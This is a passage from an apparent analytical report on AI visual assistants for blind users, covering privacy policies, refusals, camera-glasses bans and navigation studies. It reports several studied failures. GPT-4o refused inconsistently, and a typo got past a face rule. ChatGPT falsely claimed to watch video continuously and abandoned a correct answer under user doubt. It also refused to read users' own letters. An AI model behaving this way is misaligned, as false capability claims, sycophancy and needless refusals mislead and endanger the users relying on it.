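OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit face recognition databases without people's consent and real-time biometric identification in public spaces. They also prohibit inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons, and classifying people by personal traits or biometric data, which includes inferring sensitive attributes. They do not expressly prohibit a plain description of someone's hair, glasses or smile. But the policies apply to people who use the models, and a model may refuse requests that the policies allow. The policies have no general exception for blind users, although OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners.

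Some of the limits reflect the law. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* lists bans on inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, and on using biometric data to infer someone's race or religion. The EU's ban on real-time identification in public applies to law enforcement, while OpenAI's applies to everyone. A blind person who wants to know which friend is across the street is therefore subject to OpenAI's rule but not that EU ban, though other privacy laws may apply.

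In its clearest statement on faces, from July 2024, Be My Eyes (2024) announced that feedback from 19,000 blind testers had persuaded OpenAI to allow fuller facial descriptions. It is harder to establish what Microsoft, Google and Meta allow. Microsoft's terms for its Azure OpenAI service, which other companies use to build products, banned emotion recognition and other facial analysis in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. Those terms don't establish what Microsoft's own Seeing AI will tell a blind user about a face today, and Google's position on Gemini and Meta's position on its glasses are no clearer. Someone choosing an assistant may have to try each one to find out.

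### Refusals in everyday use

The diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues shows how a model applied such rules in late 2024. For 59 of the 549 answerable questions, GPT-4o replied that it could not provide the information. Of these 59 questions, 28 were about text and 15 were about identifying people or objects.

The study counted refusals and abstentions together. The researchers judged that all 59 photographs held enough evidence for an answer, so any abstentions were mistakes. Most of the 28 text cases were probably refusals, because the researchers attribute them mainly to GPT-4o treating the content as sensitive. The 15 cases about people and objects are harder to classify, since few rules would stop a model from naming an object.

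When participants asked about text, GPT-4o still gave false information about twice as often as it withheld an answer.

GPT-4o also applied its rules inconsistently. It would not read the personal details on one participant's mail, but it read another participant a whole letter, including details of his salary payments. It repeatedly refused to tell one person about gender or eye color, but described two others' own appearance to them. A fourth person got around the rule by accident with the garbled request "Discord a man there." The researchers conclude that the content, the wording of the request and the composition of the photograph all affected whether GPT-4o answered.

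A rule that a typing error can defeat gives bystanders little protection and confuses users. In principle, a new photograph can't help after a refusal, but with rules this uneven it sometimes might, so users can't learn when to stop trying.

### When a privacy rule costs the user privacy

A blind person who has to show an unread letter to a relative, neighbor or volunteer loses privacy. This loss increases R, the term in the earlier formula for the harm of getting no answer.

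Sharma, Ide and colleagues (2025), in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*, interviewed 21 people in the United States who used generative AI. The interviews took place between November 2024 and January 2025. Fourteen participants were totally blind and seven had some light perception. Several preferred AI for private material because nobody they knew had to see it. One participant used it to read tax documents at night because she didn't want to wake anyone up. She trusted it less than her family but more than volunteers. Another used it to understand a mammogram report instead of asking her sister to consult her brother-in-law.

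Refusing to read people their own letters is hard to justify on privacy grounds. Most leading models run on a company's servers, so the app has already uploaded the photograph by the time the model refuses. The refusal keeps the contents from the user but not from the company. If the user then asks a volunteer to read the letter, another person sees it.

A better reason to refuse is that the letter might belong to someone else, but a model usually can't tell from a photograph whether the user has a right to read it. Some of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed handled other people's documents at work, and one reviewed papers to decide who qualified for benefits. A sighted colleague could read the same pages without asking anyone. An employer's confidentiality rules are a better safeguard than a refusal by the model. One participant who worked in finance said he would ask his boss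 before using AI on confidential documents.

Using AI also exposes people to the company that runs it. SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026) recounts an investigation by two Swedish newspapers, which found that contract workers in Kenya had reviewed footage from Meta's glasses, including some from bedrooms and bathrooms. A person who uses AI instead of a volunteer to keep a letter private may therefore still be showing it to a stranger. Be My Eyes promised in 2024 not to share Be My AI photographs with other companies for training, except in tests for which users give separate permission.

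One of the interviewees avoided AI for medical records and relied on relatives or on Aira's agents, who work under confidentiality agreements. Another would not give an AI a photograph taken at an expensive restaurant because he feared he could lose his disability benefits as a result.

A private answer can also be wrong. One participant photographed a pregnancy test, and the AI said several times that it was positive. After more photographs it said the test was negative, and the participant felt relieved. The account doesn't show whether the last answer was correct. It would have been safer for the AI to decline to read the test and suggest having a clinic confirm the result than to give either answer.

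### The case for withholding information about faces

Analyzing faces also affects other people's privacy. Passersby have not agreed to let a company do this, and a tool that names strangers would be useful to stalkers.

Blind users' main argument is that they want what sighted people already have. This supports describing faces, since sighted people can see that a man has a beard and is smiling, and recognizing friends and colleagues, which sighted people do all day. It doesn't support naming strangers, which sighted people can't do by looking either. Redmond compares the issue to guide dogs, whose owners' rights take precedence over a taxi driver's objection to animals, and leaves open whether the same should hold for faces. The analogy fits description better than identification, because a guide dog collects no information about the driver.

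Redmond's own experience shows that the boundary can leak. Be My AI once gave him somebody's name without his asking.

Wrong guesses are another reason for caution, because a wrong name could lead a blind person to greet, trust or avoid the wrong individual. Guesses about expressions can mislead too. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* describes a blind man who was given descriptions of his hair color and expressions that did not match what he believed about himself. He said, "This kind of thing can make you feel insecure." He had no direct way to check whether he or the model was wrong.

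But vague descriptions also cause problems, some of them for other people. One woman in the interviews wanted to post a photograph and was told only that it showed "two people," not who stood on which side. Another asked whether her child was in a photograph from a dinner, because she did not share pictures of the child on social media. An assistant that refused every image containing a person would have prevented that check and made the child's privacy harder to protect.

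### The 2026 backlash against camera glasses

Bystanders have objected much more strongly since camera glasses became popular. SmarterArticles reports that a BBC investigation in January 2026 found dozens of male influencers who had used Ray-Ban Meta glasses to film women without their knowledge. One video of a 21-year-old woman on her lunch break included her phone number and drew 1.3 million views.

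British venues reacted to smart glasses in August. The pub chain Wetherspoons told staff that customers could not record others without consent. ATG Theatres said it would ask audiences to take the glasses off, and the courts of England and Wales banned them, with confiscation on entry. Cinemas also considered a ban, though more because of piracy than privacy, according to TechRadar's *Meta smart glasses could soon be banned in cinemas*. Beyond these British cases, *More Music Venues Ban Smart Glasses To Protect Fan Privacy* (Houghton, 2026) reports bans at concerts and festivals, and *Some places have already banned AI glasses* (Parvez, 2026) reports bans in schools.

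The effect on blind wearers depends on the rule. A ban on recording other people may still let a blind customer use the glasses to have the menu read out, but requiring customers to remove the glasses prevents every use, including calls to a sighted helper. In October, the Royal National Institute of Blind People and the charity Guide Dogs warned that venue bans could exclude disabled people. They urged venues to treat the glasses as a reasonable adjustment under the Equality Act, the British law that requires organizations to accommodate disabled people.

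Wearers may also face suspicion where the glasses aren't banned. Aled Brassington, an optometrist near Manchester, says that most people who buy the glasses from him have a visual impairment or a learning difficulty. He wrote to the Guardian that, because of headlines about "pervert glasses", his patients now worry that strangers will assume the worst of them. *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* (Bell, 2026) reports a similar effect on wearers in general. These accounts don't show how many blind people have stopped wearing the glasses.

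Phones can attract suspicion too. Sharma and colleagues interviewed one person who made a store employee suspicious by photographing a medicine bottle several times. Another interviewee felt awkward holding up his phone as a bus approached, because people might think he was photographing them.

Colin Hughes, who has severe muscular dystrophy and operates his smart glasses by voice, argues that safety measures should distinguish recording from the many functions that don't record. This distinction works well for calls and messages but less well for scene descriptions, because the glasses still have to capture an image and usually send it to a server, and a bystander can't tell what happens to the image afterward.

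*Through the looking glass*, a legal commentary from Doughty Street, explains that British courts consider factors such as the place, the purpose and the lack of consent, and that targeted or covert recording is very different from capturing someone who happens to be in the background. By that reasoning, asking for a description of a waiting room is much easier to defend than secretly filming one woman in it.

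On November 30, Britain's Liberal Democrats proposed letting only blind and partially sighted people buy camera glasses. According to *UK Urged to Limit Camera Smart Glasses to Blind Buyers Only* (Faisal, 2026), buyers would need a certificate of vision impairment or an assessment from a National Health Service specialist. The glasses would have recording lights and shutter sounds that wearers could not switch off.

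The plan would protect blind people's access and might reduce suspicion of them, but anyone who wore the glasses would in effect disclose a disability. The plan would also exclude people like Hughes. A much smaller market could mean higher prices or fewer products, since blind buyers now benefit from glasses made for everyone. A company could also still mishandle footage from a blind person's glasses. The White Hatter's *Accessibility Shouldn’t Be a Shield for Poor Technology Design & Privacy Concerns* (2026) argues that companies should face scrutiny over how they design such devices, even if the devices benefit blind people.

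### How well the proposed compromises would work

**Describing without naming** restores most of what users lost in September 2023. It works best for visible details, such as "a tall woman with gray hair and a red coat," which may be all a user needs to pick out a friend. It works less well when the user wants to know who is where in a group photograph. Age, race and mood remain difficult because the assistant has to infer them, but it could mention a smile or skin tone and leave the conclusion to the user.

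**Recognizing only enrolled contacts** would let a friend agree to be on the user's list. Seeing AI offered a version of this when it launched in 2017. The software compares each face with the list and gives a name only if there is a match. But it has to analyze the faces of people who never agreed to this, even if it deletes the measurements immediately.

False matches also become more likely when the software scans continuously. Suppose, for illustration, that a user has 50 contacts and passes 200 strangers a day, and each comparison has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match. The software would make 10,000 comparisons a day, with a 63% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If it instead checks one face when the user asks, the chance is about 0.5%. Checking only on request would also avoid scanning most bystanders. A user who knows a friend's voice can quickly notice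 a false match in conversation, but the error matters more when the user is deciding whether to open the front door. Under OpenAI's current rules, a company would probably need an exception to offer such a feature in public spaces.

Many interviewees wanted images to be processed on the device. This would keep letters and faces off company servers and so remove one reason for refusing. But a phone or a pair of glasses can run only a fairly small model, which will often make more errors than a large one. Those errors could make on-device processing more dangerous for tasks such as reading a letter about a medicine dose.

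**Warning the user** suits private documents better than refusing to read them. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that an assistant could tell the user that an address is in the picture and help them move it out of the frame, unless they want it read. One of Sharma and colleagues' participants, talking about sorting mail, pointed out that a blind person may not know that a letter is private until it is read. The assistant could say that the page contains salary details and ask before reading them aloud, so that a user on a bus could keep other passengers from hearing them.

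**Stating the reason for a refusal and the next step** helps even when the rule on what the assistant may reveal stays the same. "I can't help with that" could become "The letter is in focus, but I'm not allowed to read account numbers, so another photo won't help." The next step should preserve the user's privacy where possible. Ordinary text recognition, which converts print to speech without composing an answer, often does. One interviewee had used Seeing AI's short-text function many times to read a rental document without needing to show it to anyone.

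## Navigation: live video sessions, benchmarks and trials of guidance systems

A person reading a letter can take another photograph or listen to the answer again, but someone walking toward a flight of steps needs a warning before reaching them. The warning must also give the right location. If an assistant says "steps on your left" when the steps are straight ahead, the user can fall, whereas placing a kettle on the wrong side of the stove delays the user by only a few seconds.

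### How far a person walks while waiting

If an assistant takes three seconds to respond, a person walking at an ordinary pace of 1.2 meters a second covers 3.6 meters before hearing the answer. A warning about a step that was three meters away when the camera captured it would come too late.

Processing time is only part of the delay:

distance walked = speed × (processing time + time to speak the warning + reaction time)

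At 200 words a minute, a 12-word warning takes 3.6 seconds to speak. Allowing one second each for processing and reaction, someone walking at 1.2 meters per second who listens to the whole warning covers 6.7 meters before responding. The word "stop" takes 0.3 seconds, which cuts the distance to 2.8 meters. Walking at half the speed halves both distances, but people usually slow down only if they have reason to expect a hazard.

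Delay also makes directions go out of date. If the user turns 90 degrees to the right while the software processes a picture, an object that was on the right is now straight ahead.

An assistant's silence is harder to interpret on a walk than at a kitchen table. An assistant that is supposed to give warnings may be silent because the path is clear, but also because it has missed a hazard, it is still processing the picture, the phone has lost its connection, or it can't speak without a question. In any of these cases, a listener can reasonably take the silence to mean that the path is clear.

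### ChatGPT's live video mode in an unfamiliar building

Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, observed eight people using the live video mode that OpenAI released in December 2024. Six participants described themselves as blind and two as having low vision. Four of the nine tasks involved objects, such as telling two spice bottles apart. In the other five, participants looked for an umbrella in a room, looked for the stairs or elevator, asked about a building's interior, looked for a sheltered bench outdoors and worked out how to describe their location to a rideshare driver. Two researchers walked with each participant and stepped in when safety required it.

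ChatGPT's live video mode did well when an object was still and in plain view. It correctly picked out the chocolate bar with the most cocoa from a set of three, and it told one participant how to tilt a wrapper to reduce the glare. But its directions were mostly inaccurate or unclear. It told one woman there was a staircase behind her, although her camera was pointing forward and the researchers' video showed no staircase there. Another woman was facing a wooden door while looking for the elevator, and it told her the elevator should be behind the door. When she asked why, it replied, "I assumed it based on typical building layouts."

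This was a guess based on what is usual, like the drug strengths discussed earlier. A person who follows such a guess in a hallway can go through the wrong door.

ChatGPT also gave directions that did not account for where people had already been. It sent two participants back to parts of the room they had just searched, and outdoors it told one of them to turn around when she already had.

### False promises and false confirmations

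One participant told ChatGPT that he was going to rotate a spice bottle and asked it to tell him when it could read the main label. It agreed, then stayed silent. "Well, I spun it all the way around, and you never stopped me," he said.

Another participant correctly suspected that the mode did not analyze the video continuously, and told it so. ChatGPT replied that it could see the camera feed in real time and describe things as he moved, without needing specific questions. It gave one description, then said nothing more as he panned the camera around the room. All eight participants tried to get continuous descriptions, and none succeeded, because the mode responded only when the user spoke.

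The man with the bottle could tell that something had gone wrong because he knew the label must have passed in front of the camera. A person walking down a sidewalk doesn't know whether there are obstacles ahead. If an assistant agrees to mention obstacles and then stays silent, that is also what the person would expect on a clear path, so the false promise makes the silence more misleading than if the assistant had promised nothing.

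Participants adapted by asking short questions repeatedly. One woman asked "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times before ChatGPT located it. This is tedious but safe when looking for an umbrella. It is riskier for detecting obstacles, because someone who walks at 1.2 meters per second and asks every five seconds covers six meters between questions.

Asking again could also turn a right answer into a wrong one. A participant held up two spray bottles, and ChatGPT correctly named the scent as ruby grapefruit. When she asked whether it was sure the scent wasn't peppermint citrus, it changed its answer, then wrongly told her that the label said peppermint citrus. She asked where ruby grapefruit had come from, and it replied that it had misspoken and thanked her for the correction. This is clearer evidence of sycophancy than the supermarket price in the Be My AI study, because the user's suggestion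 in that case happened to be right.

For someone walking, the equivalent question would be "The way ahead is clear, isn't it?" The participant with the spray bottles noticed the same tendency when she asked about signs and ChatGPT answered as if there were some. It also gave people it had sent the wrong way cheerful messages such as "You're almost there! Just a few steps forward." One participant worried about hearing this while "getting ready to step off" an edge.

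Chang and colleagues describe what went wrong but not how often, and they did not compare ChatGPT with a cane alone. OpenAI has since replaced its models, so the imaginary staircase ChatGPT described is weak evidence about the current version. Users can easily check whether the assistant still promises alerts it doesn't give by asking it to speak up when it sees a cup, waiting a while, and then moving a cup into view. Passing this test would show only that the assistant can speak unprompted, not that it reliably notices curbs.

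### How participants combined it with a cane and hearing

Participants relied on their own orientation and mobility skills to get around. In hallways, they used a white cane and asked about elevators and signs, but seldom about obstacles that the cane would find. In rooms, they felt their way along walls and tables and asked whether the umbrella was nearby. ChatGPT briefly displayed a warning against using the mode for live navigation, but screen reader users could not access it.

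One woman with some usable vision in her left eye was looking for the building's entrance. ChatGPT directed her to a set of glass doors, which she couldn't see, so she asked for another landmark. It told her to head toward a bright area. She could see the light and also listened for people coming in, so she had two ways to check her direction as she walked. Another participant could hear people talking, but she wanted the assistant to tell her about the seats they might be using, which she couldn't hear.

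This division of labor is sensible because it limits the harm from many wrong answers. If ChatGPT puts the elevator on the wrong side of the hallway, the user's cane hits a wall and they lose some time. A cane also finds the edge of a step, whatever the assistant reports. It gives much less protection against a hanging branch or a quiet electric car, and the user can't hear the branch either. The user would rely on the assistant most for these hazards, where its answers are hardest to check.

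### Missed hazards and false alarms

An assistant that gives warnings without being asked can miss a hazard or warn of one that isn't there. A missed hazard can lead to a fall. A false alarm makes a person stop or step aside for nothing and can drown out the sound of traffic. Frequent false alarms also give people a reason to ignore later warnings.

False alarms can outnumber real warnings even when the software seems accurate. Suppose an assistant checks the camera once a second during a 20-minute walk, and 20 of the 1,200 pictures show a new hazard. If it catches 90% of the hazards and wrongly warns about 2% of the other pictures, the user hears 18 real warnings and about 24 false ones.

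VIABench, a video benchmark published by Liu and colleagues in July 2026, tests whether models can give such warnings at the right time. Visually impaired people had recorded 530 of its 761 videos and posted them online. These make up about 44 of the benchmark's 47 hours. Trained annotators acted out the other 231 videos to provide examples of step-by-step guidance. The models had to alert a person to things such as steps, obstacles and traffic lights, answer spoken-style questions, and guide a person through a task.

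For each event, annotators marked the period during which a warning would be useful. For most obstacles, they used a range of about 1.5 to 2 meters ahead and half a meter to either side, so that distant objects would not set off constant warnings. A person walking at 1.2 meters a second would cover that distance ahead in 1.3 to 1.7 seconds.

| Model | Reminder events caught | Reminder score | Question score | Guidance score |
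|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 21.9 | 62.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 21.3 | 58.8 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o | – | 19.2 | 56.6 | 43.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 43.0% | 18.5 | 39.5 | 20.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 44.9% | 10.8 | 37.3 | 19.3 |
| LiveCC | 75.8% | 3.1 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| VideoLLM-online-8B | 4.6% | 0.2 | 28.6 | 13.9 |

A reminder earned points only if it came at the right time, and its score depended on how well the content matched the annotators' text. GPT-5 graded the answers, including its own, which may have favored it. It had the highest overall score, 28.8 out of 100. Newer versions have since replaced the three commercial models that topped the table.

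The second column shows why missed hazards and false alarms need separate measurements. LLaVA-OneVision missed more than half of the events. LiveCC, a model designed to comment on video as it plays, caught three quarters of them, but Liu and colleagues attribute this to near-constant narration. It was usually narrating when a hazard appeared, but rarely about the hazard. The scoring formulas do not subtract points for unnecessary warnings, even though constant narration would make it harder for a user to listen for cars.

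A low catch rate also makes the assistant's silence less informative. Suppose a walker meets a hazard on one in ten stretches of path, and the assistant never gives a false alarm. If it catches 45% of hazards, its silence lowers the chance of a hazard from 10% to 5.8%. If it caught 95%, its silence would lower the chance to about 0.6%.

The open models also had difficulty producing the right warning when the timing was chosen for them. In a separate test, the researchers gave them the 32 video frames just before a warning was due. The best model, InternVL3.5-8B, averaged 43.9, but it scored only 5.2 at noticing that the person was drifting off course, which requires tracking direction over time.

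Scores on street crossings varied widely by task. For reminders that help a person finish crossing to the other side, GPT-5 scored 47.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 48.8, among their highest reminder scores. For reminders about pedestrian signals, GPT-5 scored only 8.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 28.7, and for keeping the user within a crosswalk, they scored 6.0 and 4.0. The commercial models received one frame at a time and could not compare it with earlier ones, which may partly explain the low crosswalk scores. Comparing frames matters a lot for judging whether someone is veering, but less for reading a signal.

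These scores are based on which video frame triggered a reminder, so they don't include the delay before a listener would have heard it. Liu and colleagues timed two of the open models on a single graphics processor. Qwen2.5-VL-7B took about 4.6 seconds to respond to 32 frames, during which a person would have walked 5.5 meters. InternVL3.5 took about 15.5 seconds, during which a person would have walked 18.6 meters. Both distances are far beyond the two-meter warning range. VideoLLM-online could process ten frames a second but detected almost nothing.

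One of the benchmark's examples also shows how a user's mistaken question can mislead a model. A person standing on a fixed staircase asked why the escalator wasn't moving. The two open models in the example accepted the premise, and one suggested that the escalator might be out of service. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly replied that the person was on stairs. But GPT-5 then gave unsafe advice, suggesting that the person move left or right to find an escalator handrail and step on if it was moving, without mentioning which way either escalator ran.

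VIABench probably gives too much weight to some misses that would matter little in practice. Its annotators marked events by sight alone, but a blind walker may already have heard the approaching person or touched the wall. The benchmark also weights obstacles equally whether or not a cane would find them.

### WalkVLM: fewer words and fewer interruptions

In *Walk Well*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to keep a walking assistant from talking too much. They trained a model called WalkVLM to give short walking reminders, and added a small separate network that uses recent frames to determine whether the main model should speak. Their dataset has 12,000 annotated video clips from ten cities in Europe and Asia. About 80% of the footage came from YouTube, and annotators filmed the rest with cameras at chest height. To find out what information a walker needs, the team had one person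 wear an eye mask while another gave directions from behind. Sighted people in eye masks lack the training and experience of blind cane users, so the reminders may describe more than a skilled traveler wants.

The researchers compared WalkVLM with GPT-4o and several small open models, all from 2024. On a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap between a reminder and the human version, WalkVLM scored 0.191 and GPT-4o 0.078. Word overlap is a weak indicator of safety because "car at 11 o'clock" and "car at 1 o'clock" share most of their words but put the car on opposite sides.

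Eight annotators also compared the reminders from seven models. They ranked WalkVLM's as the most concise 68% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4o. WalkVLM's lead was much smaller when they judged which reminder was closest in meaning to the human version, with WalkVLM ranked first 22% of the time and GPT-4o 20%.

Yuan and colleagues tested for unnecessary interruptions by having the models rate the current danger as low, medium or high, with a high rating triggering a warning. WalkVLM had an F1 score of 0.505 out of 1, compared with 0.449 for Qwen2-VL and 0.430 for GPT-4o. The team interprets a higher score as less redundancy, but F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in a single number, so it doesn't show whether WalkVLM dropped only useless warnings or useful ones as well.

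The team also ran a small test with three visually impaired people, who walked the same route with and without WalkVLM. A human helper gave them 24, 22 and 28 reminders when they used it, and 35, 33 and 37 when they didn't, a reduction of about 30%. The result is somewhat more convincing because everyone walked with WalkVLM first, so familiarity with the route should have helped them on the walk without it. Each person still needed at least 22 reminders, and the count does not separate a reminder about a wrong turn from one that prevented a collision. The researchers acknowledge that the model still misjudged some obstacles and directions and often failed to put the most urgent event first.

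### Rating the danger at a crosswalk

Street crossings involve most of these difficulties, and mistakes there are the most dangerous. In *Is it safe to cross?*, Hwang, Kwon and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4V to rate how safe it was to cross in 55 images, from −2 (a car is coming) to 2 (totally safe). Each image combined front, left, right and ground views from cameras on a four-legged robot. One researcher steered the robot by remote control, and another drove a car toward the crosswalk to create dangerous scenes.

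With the images alone, GPT-4V gave the right rating for 14 of the 55, or 25%. Random guessing among five ratings would average 20%. Telling the model to work through a list of steps lowered its accuracy to 16%. Drawing boxes around detected objects raised it to 33%, and either outlining the objects or adding an arrow for the average motion in each view raised it to 45%. Motion matters because a moving car and a parked one can look the same in a still picture.

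This accuracy figure also counts harmless and dangerous errors equally. If the correct rating for an approaching car is −2, a rating of −1 still means not to cross, but a rating of 2 could get somebody killed. In two examples in the paper, GPT-4V reported that no car was approaching when one was, but still rated the crossing as unsafe because the pedestrian signal was red. With a green signal, the same mistake could have led it to advise crossing. When the researchers added the motion arrows, the model reported the car.

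The answer key also does not distinguish "no moving car" from "moving car not visible", so a scene could count as safe when an approaching car was hidden behind a van or outside the frame. GPT-4V has long been obsolete, and 55 images are too few to estimate the rate of a rare but deadly error. Even if a model made no dangerous errors in 55 scenes, its true rate of such errors could be as high as about 5%.

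### Systems that measure distance and position

Developers can avoid some of these errors by using the language model for fewer tasks. A depth sensor measures how far away surfaces are, for example by timing reflected light, so it can detect an obstacle without recognizing what it is. A language model can name the obstacle but may be wrong about where it is. *MR.NAVI* (2025), a mixed-reality system, therefore uses a language model to describe the scene and answer questions, a depth sensor to find obstacles, and Google Maps for routes and public transport. It plays a sound from the direction of the clear path instead of giving a spoken explanation. For users with partial sight, it also displays obstacles as white cubes and the suggested direction as a blue sphere.

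Harvard SEAS's *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision* describes Mobilio, a phone app that guides people with beeps. The user wears the phone on the chest, and the app combines GPS and motion sensors with the camera and, if the phone has one, a laser depth sensor. An image model trained on pictures from a pedestrian's viewpoint marks out sidewalks, crosswalks and roads. Beeps from the left or right indicate which way to steer, and the app adjusts them according to how accurately the user follows them. Everything runs on the phone, so a lost connection doesn't interrupt the guidance. Because the app uses beeps instead of sentences, it can't describe a staircase that isn't there, as ChatGPT did, but its image model can still mistake a road for a sidewalk.

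Researchers tested the Mobilio app with 14 people, nine blind and five with a visual impairment. Each person completed a planned outdoor path and an indoor obstacle course, once with Mobilio and a white cane and once with Google Maps and a cane. On the outdoor path, they were 13% faster on average with Mobilio and needed about 72% fewer verbal corrections, according to Nature Asia's *AI smartphone app helps people with blindness navigate outdoors* (2026). On the indoor course, they made 41% fewer contacts with their surroundings when using Mobilio but took about 17% longer.

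The higher speed and the fewer contacts came from different courses. Harvard SEAS gives the 13% and the 41% in one sentence and leaves out the slower indoor time, so readers could think that people moved faster and hit less at the same time. Contacts may have fallen partly because people walked more slowly, though slowing down after a warning is a normal way for such a system to prevent collisions. The indoor comparison also favored Mobilio because Google Maps gives turn-by-turn directions and does not detect obstacles. The indoor result is best read as a comparison between a cane with Mobilio and a cane with little other help.

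Mobilio also guided people to their destination about as reliably as a human guide did, according to Harvard SEAS. That is a strong result for a phone app, but the test involved 14 people on planned courses. Nature Asia reports that the researchers want to test it in more places and weather conditions, and over longer periods in the community.

Other systems keep spoken language but check it against sensors. *Multimodal Navigation System for Visually Impaired Users* (Lin, Fan and Chang, 2026) describes an indoor guide built around GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The system uses a depth camera on the user's head to locate them on a stored map. Ordinary search software then finds the shortest route, so the language model doesn't have to guess a route from what buildings are usually like. The model turns the list of rooms into directions. A separate detector looks for doors, stairs, chairs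 and other objects, and adds any it finds to the model's text input.

The researchers tested the detector's effect on about 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appeared in an ordinary photograph. The hardest questions asked about objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. When GPT-4o-mini alone reported such an object, it was wrong 7.0% of the time. Adding the detector reduced this to 5.5%. The system still missed 23% of the objects that were there, almost exactly as many as without the detector. The design helps explain this result. The software passed the detector's findings to the language model, but when both overlooked an object, nothing could correct the error.

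Members of the research team then followed the system's directions through a campus building, with no blind participants. On a route without added obstacles, the system took an average of 3.3 seconds to produce each of four messages, during which a person would walk 3.9 meters. On a route that included stairs, it took 7.2 seconds, or 8.7 meters of walking. Lin and colleagues mention unstable wireless connections in stairwells as a possible cause of delay, so the system may be slowest where a late warning is most dangerous. Its sample warnings, such as "There is a chair ahead," don't state a distance. People have to draw and label the map by hand, so a closed staircase will stay on the route until someone updates the map.

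Accurate positioning matters most near the end of a trip. Niantic Spatial's *NaviNote* (2026) describes a person whose phone places the destination three meters away, but because GPS has drifted, the destination could be in any direction. NaviNote addresses this by matching the phone's camera view to an earlier scan of the area, so it can work only where a scan exists. UNav, an app from New York University, guides people step by step indoors and outdoors. NYU Langone Health reports that 20 blind and low-vision people made fewer wrong turns and cane contacts with it than with in-person travel directions. The reduction in wrong turns is probably the more useful result, because a cane contact is not an injury and cane users often touch a wall on purpose to keep their bearings.

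### Who took part, and whether there was traffic

| Test | Blind or low-vision participants | Setting | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT live video (Chang and colleagues) | 8 | Unfamiliar building and its surroundings | No crossing task |
| VIABench (Liu and colleagues) | Recorded most of the video, but the models did not guide them | Everyday streets and buildings | On video only |
| WalkVLM walk (Yuan and colleagues) | 3 | One route, walked twice | No separate result |
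| GPT-4V at crosswalks (Hwang and colleagues) | None | Crosswalks, filmed by a robot | A researcher drove a car to stage danger |
| Mobilio (Nature Asia) | 14 | Planned outdoor path and indoor obstacle course | No separate result |
| Indoor guide (Lin and colleagues) | None | Campus building | None |

None of the results in the table measures whether an assistant helps a blind person cross safely in moving traffic. Mobilio's results support using an app alongside a cane to follow a path, but not to decide when to step off a curb. The crosswalk study did test that decision, but nobody was relying on the model and the driver knew about the test.

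Researchers have good ethical reasons not to send blind participants into traffic on the advice of experimental software. They could instead have participants stand safely back from the curb, listen to the street, and signal when they would start to cross, both with and without the assistant. Comparing those signals with the gaps between cars would show how often the assistant led people to choose a dangerous moment and how often it made them wait when they could have crossed safely.

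## What users report: interviews, a national survey and incidents

Most of the evidence on how people cope with errors outside laboratories and planned test courses comes from their own accounts. People can't report errors they didn't notice, and participants in Hong and Kacorri's experiment missed about half of the errors. These accounts are therefore better evidence of how people check answers than of how often the answers are wrong.

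### The errors people noticed and how they checked

For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people in September and October 2023. One had low vision, and the researchers classed the other 25 as totally blind, including 12 with some light perception. All 26 used Microsoft's Seeing AI, but only seven used Be My AI, so most of the errors they described came from older software that recognizes print or objects without using a language model to write the answer.

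Layout caused many of these errors. One participant understood from Seeing AI that some work paperwork was due on October 1, but the date on the document, 10/01, meant January 10. Another tried to follow a recipe on a brownie box and heard a few lines of it, then some nutrition facts, then more of the recipe. The app also read the text next to a checkbox without mentioning the box, so a listener wouldn't know there was anything to fill in. None of this was hallucination, since every word was on the page. Newer models may keep columns apart better, but a date like 10/01 is ambiguous to any reader who doesn't know which country's format the writer used.

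Other errors depended on language and culture. Seeing AI did not support Arabic, and when one participant pointed it at a Quran with English and Arabic side by side, it failed to capture the English too. Another participant had a T-shirt showing an Apsara, a crowned female dancer from Cambodian tradition, and the app described her as an animal. The owner rejected this at once, knowing that none of their shirts had an animal on it.

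Participants checked answers in several ways:

| Way of checking | What happened | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | An app suggested that a package was an ice pop or an ice cream bar. The owner felt corn on the cob under cellophane. | The object needs a distinctive feel |
| Memory of a fabric | Seeing AI reported a light blue shirt. The owner recognized the material of a lavender one. | The owner has to know the garment already |
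| Trying the answer out | Be My AI gave a wrong extension for an office phone. The user dialed it and reached the school counselor. | The trial has to be harmless |
| Asking someone nearby | Be My AI described a vending machine in a staff room, which surprised the user. Someone there confirmed it. | Somebody has to be there |
| A second app | TapTapSee and Seeing AI disagreed about whether an object was a clock or a hat. | Either app could be wrong, or both |
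| A web search | A user looked up an unfamiliar brand to see whether it existed. | A real brand can still be the wrong one |

Users made many of these checks because the answer surprised them, as with the vending machine, which turned out to be real. The phone extension sounded normal, but the user tested it anyway because family would call that number in an emergency. Testing an answer before relying on it can reveal an error even when the answer sounds plausible, but users can't safely test a dose this way.

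Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visual Perception*, interviewed 14 Be My AI users, ten blind and four with low vision, and examined 50 of the app's descriptions, 28 of which came from social media posts between September 2023 and March 2024. Four of the 14 users had noticed the app describing things that weren't there. When it described an object behind one user, she felt around, found nothing, and asked a person, who confirmed that nothing was there. Another knew her home well enough to dismiss the objects it described next to her dogs. Both checks work less well in an unfamiliar place, such as a hotel room. The other ten users may also have received descriptions of nonexistent objects without finding out.

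An accurate description can also leave out what matters. A user photographed eggs in a frying pan, and Be My AI described the yolks, the whites and the pan. It reported a small piece of shell near the broken yolk only when she asked about shells. She knew to ask because bits of shell are a common nuisance, but users won't ask about a problem they don't suspect.

### When people let an answer stand

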